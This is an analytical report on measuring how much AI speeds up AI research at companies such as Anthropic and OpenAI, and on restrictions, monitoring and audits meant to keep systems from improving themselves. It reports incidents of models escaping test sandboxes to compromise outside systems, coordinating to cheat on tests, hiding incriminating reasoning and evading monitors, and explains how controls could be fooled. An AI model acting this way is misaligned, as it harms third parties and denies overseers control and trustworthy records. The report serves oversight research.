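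A rating of High also does not show that a model can improve itself without people. An excellent assistant that does nothing until a researcher gives it a task would qualify. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was a valuable research assistant is therefore compatible with Yi and Gosai's conclusion two weeks later that recursive self-improvement had not arrived, since they doubted that any model could sustain the whole process alone.

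## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI development inside companies

OpenAI's tests give only indirect evidence of how much a model helps the company's researchers. Records of the research itself are more direct. A company can measure how much code AI writes, how much time it saves and how many experiments it makes possible, and can check whether its models are improving faster than before.

### Code

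Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

A high share of AI-written code doesn't imply faster work. If an engineer used to write 100 lines a day and now writes 20 while Claude writes 80, Claude's share is 80% but the total output is the same. Anthropic therefore also tracked the amount of code merged per engineer per day. It stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, then began to climb, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code overstate the gain. AI code may be wordier, for instance, and people are more likely to build things they would once have skipped when code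 takes less effort to produce.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much eight times as much code would increase research output. In every economic model that Kwa considered, a researcher's total output more than doubles if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In one simple model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by all other work, so eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output. This model overestimates the gain if a researcher can only make sense of two experiments a week, because code for sixteen will not produce any more research.

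### Time saved

A randomised trial is the cleanest way to measure time saved. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

That result is out of date because it concerned the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that newer models probably do speed developers up, but that its trial had become unreliable because developers left out of the trial tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR treated its new estimate as a likely lower bound on the speedup.

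This kind of selection can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take six hours without AI. If AI makes five of them three times faster and doesn't help with the rest, it cuts the total from 60 hours to 40. But if the developer leaves those five out of the trial, the trial will find no effect. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments, in which developers might be more willing to follow the rules.

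Asking people is easier, but the 2025 trial showed how wrong their answers can be. METR (2026) found that the staff survey Anthropic had relied on to assess Claude Opus 4.6 provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but based that view on other evidence, including its own tests.

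Even an accurate figure for time saved can overstate the value of AI's help. In a larger survey of its own, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, meaning how long tasks take, and value, meaning what a person's team or managers would find useful. An agent might draw a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a day by hand, but the chart may be worth very little if nobody would have spent a day on it.

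### Experiments and agents at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. Until June, agents' total running time was less than the total time people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

These figures measure inputs to research. The number of experiments per active experimenter is closer to a measure of output, and in August it was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly over that time, so the agents may not account for the whole increase. More experiments also don't necessarily mean more discoveries, especially if researchers are now running the less promising experiments they used to skip.

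Some of the best evidence in the report is informal. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked those questions instead. Staff have no obvious reason to ask colleagues for less help unless they are getting it elsewhere.

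OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. Agents could still have considerable influence on plans, since it can take only one sentence to decide to drop a project that would need thousands of lines of code.

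### Why faster coding gives a smaller overall gain

A research cycle includes work that coding agents don't speed up, such as waiting for a model to train or deciding what to try next. If coding takes up a share c of the cycle and becomes s times faster, the whole cycle becomes

1 / ((1 − c) + c/s)

times faster. With coding at half the cycle and ten times faster, the result is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8. Making coding a hundred times faster would raise this only to 1.98, and even instant coding could not take it past 2.

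Faster coding also makes the remaining work more important. Suppose a cycle takes 100 hours, with 50 spent on coding, 30 on waiting for training runs and 20 on decisions. Cutting coding to 5 hours shortens the cycle to 55 hours. Waiting then takes up 55% of the cycle and decisions 36%, so faster chips or better judgement would help far more than even faster coding.

The formula gives the length of one cycle, but a researcher with several agents can run many cycles at once. The company then completes more research per month even if each cycle still takes 55 hours, until it runs out of chips or of people to interpret the results.

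### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Speeding up one part of AI development may do little to speed up the whole, so METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the most detailed outside study of this kind. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic invited METR to do the study. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models.

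METR's work took 11 weeks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided: measurements from pre-training and later training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was helping, and forecasts for a future model. METR also interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

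METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, it used the date most employees got access. Using only public releases would have given a weaker result, because the newest models would have been left out.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gives the fullest account of the estimates:

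| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

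The overall judgement compares the pace of progress in October 2026 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Twice the earlier pace would mean that one year brings as much progress as two years did before. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a clear set of rules can grade.

The second row of the table shows how much the result depends on the index. If models solved ten more tasks last year and another ten this year, progress looks steady. It looks twice as fast if this year's tasks are spaced twice as far apart in difficulty, but nobody can observe that spacing directly. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The confidence interval in the first row doesn't account for the choice of assumption or the choice of which models to include. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025,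 which could exaggerate the later increase.

A trend can speed up for reasons other than help from AI. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. People could have invented those without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change at Anthropic. In its view, much of the speed-up in late 2025 probably had causes other than AI, but by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus.

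The 80% is a subjective estimate of AI's share of the increase in Anthropic's pace, not of its total progress. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributed 80% of the increase, or 0.8. That is 40% of current progress, assuming the contributions simply add up, and without AI the pace would be 1.2. If the pace has risen only to 1.3, AI contributed 0.24, or 18% of current progress.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including most of the reasons for the 80%. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and could disclose where a redaction affected a finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement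 about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

The assessment exposed one difference between what Anthropic published and what it believed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. In a private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below 2 but conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress.

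### Whether compute and judgement will limit the pace

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it is compatible with a doubling of overall progress. By the formula for the research cycle, doing 55% of the work 12 times faster makes the whole about twice as fast.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a similar figure from the other direction. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

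1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the two contribute equally, one unit each per year, doubling the total from 2 to 4 without extra growth in compute requires better methods to contribute 3 units. Cotra's estimate is that progress in methods must be 2 to 3 times as fast.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the pace is the square root of labour multiplied by experiment compute, making it 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute takes 4 to 9 times the labour.
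3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires more labour still. Cotra suggests roughly 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Ten times the labour here means researchers who think, read and type ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this "serial labor acceleration" and describes even a factor of 4 as very unlikely at Anthropic at the time. The agreement between Cotra's 10 and the staff's 12 is weak support for either, because Cotra's estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions and the staff's on the kind of self-report that was off by 40 percentage points in METR's trial.

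Step 2 assumes that the compute for experiments did not grow any faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. Researchers who produce more ideas need more chips to test them, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand both together. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because chips that test ideas are a separate input from those that train the final model. Tadepalli uses a model in which

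pace of better methods = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

To triple the pace through labour alone, a company would need 7.4 times the labour. If experiment compute grows by the same factor as labour, tripling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration then falls below 50%. Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, the speed-up depended on both AI and the chips.

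An episode at OpenAI suggests that compute is scarce. In August, new security rules restricted work on its Astra models, and the compute allocated to them fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so researchers evidently had other experiments waiting. OpenAI expects compute to become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort.

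METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this too. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The public evidence is too thin to support that extrapolation, because one doubling, measured over a single year with plausible values from 1.3 to 3, doesn't show whether the next will be faster or slower. Models' weak judgement could still slow progress, since OpenAI's researchers often had to intervene and models did poorly at choosing between research proposals in *TASTE*. But models can relieve this bottleneck without matching people's judgement. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. When ideas take little effort to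 try, picking the right one in advance matters less, at least for experiments that need little compute.

### What a flat line would leave open

If METR's estimate is roughly right, Anthropic's development process is already improving itself with human help. That doesn't show that Claude could do this alone, or that each model is better at it than the last. To test the second claim, Anthropic could run a swap test on its own staff. It would give one team an older model and a matched team a newer one, with the same number of chips, and compare what they achieve. Staff who refuse to give up the newer model would be a problem, as they were in METR's trial.

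Steady progress at a company does not show that its AI systems cannot improve themselves. In Cotra's model, the pace of progress stays constant when ideas become harder to find as fast as AI adds labour. If the difficulty and the labour both double every year, progress does not speed up, even though AI does more of the work each year.

The company may also have restricted its systems. OpenAI's computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, fell sharply after 20 July, when the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and it shut down the service used for training. That month's training activity would have suggested that the models had become less capable, although their skills had not changed.

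A system can exceed the limit of an inability claim even if the company's progress has barely sped up. The lowest estimate in METR's analysis is 1.1 times the earlier pace. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it is responsible for 0.08 out of 1.1, or about 7%, of the company's progress. If the company's models gain 40 points a year on some set of tasks, AI's part is 2.9 points, which exceeds a limit of 2.

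## Restricting access to weights, training and compute

A developer that cannot show a system lacks the skill to improve itself can instead restrict its access to the weights, training and compute it would need. The calculator program that could only read its table could not save an improvement, so its other skills made no difference. To support an inability claim this way, the developer has to enforce the restrictions and keep records showing that they were in force the whole time.

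### Seven controls and their records

Each of the five routes to self-improvement depends on something that a developer can withhold.

| Control | Route it closes | Record that it is in force | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only weights with a recorded hash | Changing weights | The recorded hash matches the weights on every machine that runs the model | The model cannot learn from new data |
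| Approval by two people for each training run | Changing weights, and training a successor | Signed approvals that account for all training on the company's chips | Delay and staff time |
| Separate control of training data | Writing training data | A list of every file in the training set, with its source and hash | The company loses a cheap source of worked solutions |
| Protected scaffold code | Editing the scaffold | Version history, and a hash of the software that is running | The agent cannot repair or extend its own tools |
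| Memory that the developer wipes or reviews | Creating tools, skills and memory | Logs of each wipe or review, and a listing of what remains in storage | The agent repeats work and mistakes |
| Compute quotas | Automating machine-learning research | Usage records for every chip | Fewer and smaller experiments |
| Limits on network access | Any route that uses outside skills, data or computers | Firewall logs, and failed test connections from inside | No web search or outside software |

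A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a common type, the chance that an altered file has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 10^77. A match is therefore excellent evidence that the file has not changed, but a system that could copy its weights could train the copy and leave the original alone. The developer therefore has to check the weights on every machine, using software the system cannot alter, since a compromised program could report the expected hash.

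Requiring two people to approve each training run protects against one careless employee, and against an agent that has taken over one employee's account. An inspector can check that nobody skipped the procedure by comparing the approved jobs with the hours that the chips were busy. But if a company starts 200 runs a day and both approvers spend ten minutes on each, approvals take about 67 hours a day, the full-time work of about eight people. The company could exempt small runs, but the agents in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment needed only half an hour on one chip to train a small model.

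Even a leading AI company can struggle to control its training data. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing reinforcement-learning environments (tasks with scoring rules) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. To support a claim that none of a model's output had entered its successor's training, a developer would need better records than Anthropic had then.

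Anthropic also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. For an agent's scaffold, proofs like those for Amazon's L3M can show that the agent has no permission to write to protected files. Comparing files would miss a change that exists only in a running program, so the developer should also restart the scaffold regularly from the protected copy. The agent then depends on engineers for improvements such as the better editing tool that the Darwin Gödel Machine made for itself.

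Wiping memory can also hurt performance. Without its library of programs, Voyager needed 30 rounds to make a golden sword instead of 18. Reviewing memory preserves more of its value, but someone has to read each entry and understand how it will affect the system later. Pu and colleagues note that poisoned memories can redirect an agent's later actions and that stored conversations can expose private information, so wiping also has benefits unrelated to self-improvement. They warn that existing protections need reassessing if a system can change the rules for accessing or keeping data.

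Compute quotas have to shrink as models become more efficient. At TasteVal's recent pace of doubling every three months, a quota of 40 chip-hours would have to fall to 2.5 within a year to allow only as much progress as before.

Network limits can backfire if they make an agent's task impossible. Anthropic blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. It asks outside testers who evaluate AI models' hacking skills to set similar limits and confirm them before every evaluation. It also asks them to check that each task is possible within those limits. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish, which makes them more likely to do something outside the exercise.

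### Detecting unauthorised use of compute

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and government. It recommends that developers do four things:

1. Understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even as AI takes over that work.
2. Have tools that detect AI agents seriously misusing computing power inside the company.
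3. Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
4. Have enough security to stop both people and AI systems from stealing critical software, including weights.

The first two should be in place by the time agents automate most of a company's research and engineering, and the others by the time agents can dramatically speed up progress towards catastrophic abilities.

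An agent that is allowed to run experiments already has access to chips, which it could use for an unauthorised training run or to work out how to evade its monitors. To detect such misuse, developers need to watch training, experiments and heavy use of existing models. Suggested tools include monitoring and compute limits on experiments. These should withstand models that deliberately try to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the models are trustworthy. Developers should also have a plan for cutting off an agent's access if they notice something suspicious and, if necessary, shutting the agent down.

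The recommendation is aimed at "egregious" misuse, but much smaller amounts of compute can invalidate an inability claim. A company with 100,000 chips has 2.4 million chip-hours a day. An alarm that goes off when 1% of them are unaccounted for would miss unaccounted use below 24,000 chip-hours a day, which is enough for 2,000 attempts at an RSI Bench task. To support a claim with a tight limit, the records would have to account for nearly every chip.

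The records could also be false. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that agents might compromise the company's servers and compares this to Stuxnet, malicious software that hid its code from Iranian scientists. A compromised server could report that its chips were idle while they trained a model. One safeguard is to measure activity from outside the server, for example with a separate electricity meter, because a busy chip draws much more power than an idle one.

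### How restrictions have failed

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had left the isolated environment in which it was testing their hacking skills and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. There had been warning signs weeks earlier, according to a timeline cited in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI fixed the immediate faults and resumed training, but agents recreated their communication channel within days.

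The models were looking for test answers, and there is no sign that they were trying to make themselves more capable. But the incident undermines any inability claim that relied on the test environment to keep them away from other computers. Wiping an agent's official memory may also not be enough, because agents can leave information for one another elsewhere, as the recreated channel shows.

Anthropic also reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, after a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the models connected to the internet. Because of that connection, the models did not have to escape the test environment to reach those systems. According to Anthropic, the earliest incidents happened in April, but it did not begin the review that uncovered them until 23 July. The tests ran on machines with no access to Anthropic's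 sensitive internal systems, which protected the company but not the outsiders whose systems the models entered.

The evidence had been in the transcripts for months. Anthropic says its automated checks generally ran after the fact and covered only a sample of test transcripts. If three transcripts in a set contain a violation and a reviewer reads a random 5% of the set, the chance of seeing at least one violation is only 14%. An inspector should therefore ask whether complete logs exist and what share of them anyone has read.

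*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic for several weeks. This is evidence that both companies can halt training when they want to. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing".

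### OpenAI's internal safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI introduced strict controls for training and evaluation. It soon added encryption, monitoring and a period of restricted use for GPT-6 Astra. The monitoring covers the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI also restricted access to saved copies of the model and paused any work that didn't meet these rules until it did.

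Encryption and access controls make it harder for Astra to copy or alter its own weights, but they do not prevent it from doing authorised research on its successor. The safeguards are therefore better evidence that Astra cannot secretly improve itself than that it cannot improve itself at all. They still had a drawback, because the new rules more than halved the computing power for Astra models within a week.

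Monitoring also leaves a gap between detection and response. According to Nolan, OpenAI's new tools alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and automatically pause the work if nobody resolves the alert in that time. In 30 minutes, SEAL could test 40 to 60 self-edits. If a change made before the pause remains afterward, the developer has to find and undo it.

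In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal OpenAI coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may behave better, as OpenAI's alignment tests suggest. Its misbehaviour may also be harder to see, because OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning and could sometimes evade the internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. Fewer flags support an inability claim only if the developer has shown that the monitor still catches misbehaviour planted as a test.

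### Why security skill matters

A restriction supports the claim that a system cannot improve itself only if the system cannot break it, so how strong the restriction must be depends on how good the system is at hacking. Ordinary access controls may be enough for a model that is excellent at AI research but poor at hacking. Much stronger controls are needed for a model that is excellent at hacking but poor at AI research, even though it would have less use for the chips and weights it reached.

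Suppose a system must get through two independent barriers to reach its weights, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking each one on any run. Over n runs, the chance of at least one escape is

1 − (1 − q²)ⁿ,

where q is the chance of breaking one barrier. In 10,000 runs, that comes to about 1%. With only one barrier, an escape would be almost certain. Now suppose a new model is ten times as likely to break each barrier. The same two barriers then have a 63% chance of failing at least once. Nobody has loosened a restriction, but the claim that depended on it is no longer credible.

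Even these figures are optimistic if one flaw can defeat both barriers. Anthropic admitted that its tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and said it needed several. It now wants explicit boundaries in the instructions, a check that the environment is closed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. Amodei later wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The fixes are a substantial improvement, but their number also indicates how many weaknesses a skilled system could have looked for before then.

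Restrictions on access to weights, training and compute now have to withstand the capabilities OpenAI describes at its Critical level. With the right tools and access, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance. CSIS cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that the length of security tasks leading models complete on their own doubles every few months. A developer has to reassess its restrictions at least as often as it trains a better model.

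Anthropic recommends having a model try to break out of the test environment before an evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access. This is a sensible test, but as evidence, a failed attempt has the same weaknesses as any other low score. A developer can reduce the problem by having a stronger model attack the barriers, but this isn't possible when testing the barriers around its strongest model.

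A developer that restricts access therefore still needs an upper bound on the system's skill, but at computer security instead of AI research. This can be a good trade, because the developer can add barriers until there is a safety margin even on a generous estimate of that skill. The developer also has to consider employees, who might give the system access because it persuaded them or on their own initiative.

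### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it loses all seven controls over the copies. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, give it a new scaffold and memory, and run it on as many chips as they can afford. The recorded hash still identifies the original file, but users can run an altered one. In the STaR and SEAL experiments, researchers changed the weights of open models that other organisations had released.

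A claim that an open-weight model cannot improve itself has to assume the broadest permissions, the budget of the richest likely user and no time limit. Only evidence of the model's low skill can support the claim, and that evidence has to allow for improvement methods that nobody has invented yet. A licence that forbids self-improvement doesn't help, because users can break it. The developer's best opportunity to test the model is before release, because it cannot recall the weights afterwards. It can run the improvement loops that a determined user would run and decide whether it can accept the gains.

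Theft puts the developer of a closed model in the same position. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* points out that leaked systems can keep becoming more capable, and that an agent that copied itself onto the internet might become extremely dangerous only after months or years of self-improvement. A leaked model could therefore pass every test on the day of the leak and still become a serious problem later. Preventing theft by the most capable attackers would probably take years of work and require security far beyond what leading companies practiced in 2025.

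Under the same proposal, this danger becomes acute when agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. Unlike OpenAI's High level, this threshold specifies limits on time, compute and human help, so a tester could turn it into an inability claim, but the proposal doesn't include a test. The proposal acknowledges that wider access to AI can strengthen defences, spread the benefits and reduce the concentration of power, but recommends caution above the threshold until society has shown it can withstand catastrophic attacks.

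### Companies that use AI to speed up research

Some companies want the self-improvement that these restrictions prevent. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic thinks the human role is shrinking at every step of building AI. Constantin notes that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models in November. If METR's estimates are right, withdrawing AI from Anthropic's research would cut the pace of progress by about 40%.

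*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* implies that restricting access to AI agents would reduce productivity even more later on. It defines the automation of most research as the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. A company at that point is unlikely to give up the agents voluntarily, and it could not truthfully say that its development process cannot improve itself.

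The company could still restrict what agents do without people. For example, agents might write training code and analyse results, while only two employees acting together can start a large run or put a new model into service. If the company enforces this, it can claim that its systems cannot produce a successor without human approval, which is close to what the Beijing red line requires. The approval means little unless the employees understand what they are approving. The proposal's first recommendation is therefore that developers should not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them.

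### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic is trying another compromise, which is to delay a new model's help with research instead of forbidding it. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement of 30 November that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more capable than existing ones, it will keep that model out of research on better successors for 14 days. Amodei wants to prevent a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and to give researchers time to study it first.

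Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also calls for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement, with an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competitive pressure and reports that the company may lengthen it.

If each model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, at most 26 successive models can be built in a year. Leading companies don't yet release new generations nearly that often, so the wait would matter most if development became much faster. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to that kind of chain reaction.

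Two analyses estimated the effect using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) looked at when AI would fully automate AI research and then nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) looked at when superintelligence would arrive.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
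|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days, for a wait of 60 days |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because the wait applies to each of several model generations. It remains modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. Any error in the shared forecasting model would affect both sets of estimates, so they don't confirm each other. Lifland's estimates also assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. Reece is more optimistic and expects even a 14-day wait to limit the recursive part of recursive self-improvement.

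At most, the two-week wait ensures that a new model doesn't improve its successor during that time. It isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability to. As announced, the wait is a rule for Anthropic's staff, not a technical barrier. Anthropic could enforce it technically by refusing capabilities researchers' requests to the new model, and the log of refused and accepted requests would then show whether it had kept to the rule.

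Deciding which work counts would be difficult. During the 14 days, the new model might fix a fault in training code as part of a security review, or write training data to make another model more honest, and either could also make the next model more capable. The restriction would also have to cover partly trained versions, or researchers could use a nearly finished model for months before the wait began.

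## Independent audits and safety cases

The log that would show whether Anthropic keeps to its 14-day wait would be stored on Anthropic's own servers, as are most other records relevant to a claim that an AI system cannot improve itself. People outside the company can't tell whether the log has been edited or whether a test was a serious attempt. Convincing them requires an auditor who has access to the company's internal work and no stake in the result.

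### What an outsider adds and needs

Preparing material for an outside evaluator can uncover evidence that a developer's own search missed. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January, three months earlier than any already known. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other case as serious.

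An outsider could check that result by reading a random sample of the transcripts that the search didn't flag, but many violations could still go undetected. If 3,000 transcripts contained no violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 470,000 transcripts.

To judge an inability claim, an auditor needs more than transcripts:

- the models themselves, including unreleased ones, with permission to fine-tune them, since fine-tuning was the best remedy for sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' contest
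- the records of training runs and chip use
- conversations with staff, who know which gains came from AI
- unpublished results, because a company that tried ten improvement loops could publish only the nine that failed

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, covers access to AI systems, data and documentation but not to source code, the development process or the people involved. The paper also cites a more demanding proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which would give auditors deep access for months and the authority to interview staff.

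Auditors also have to be able to publish what they find. METR's recent work at Anthropic took place under three different sets of terms:

| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive private data and interviews with staff | Could redact; removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
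| Team inside the company, announced in October 2026 | Access like an employee's | No veto, but can still require some redactions |

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the six METR staff in the last row can publish their conclusions without the company's consent. However, Anthropic can make them remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). The redactions in the November assessment show how much this power matters. The EconoTimes article also cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

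Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the requirements for evaluators, and holds that they should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still fails the independence requirement. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The companies also give METR free model access worth a lot of money. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can end the arrangement at any time.

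METR has repeatedly called Anthropic's arguments inadequate in its published reviews, which is some evidence against the charge of capture. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access after a critical report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the risk of a catastrophe from its models was low as of July. Its argument about misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely.

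Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training.

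They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The two verdicts are compatible, because the risk can be low even if the methods could not detect a higher one. In that case, though, the failure to find a higher risk is no evidence that the risk is low.

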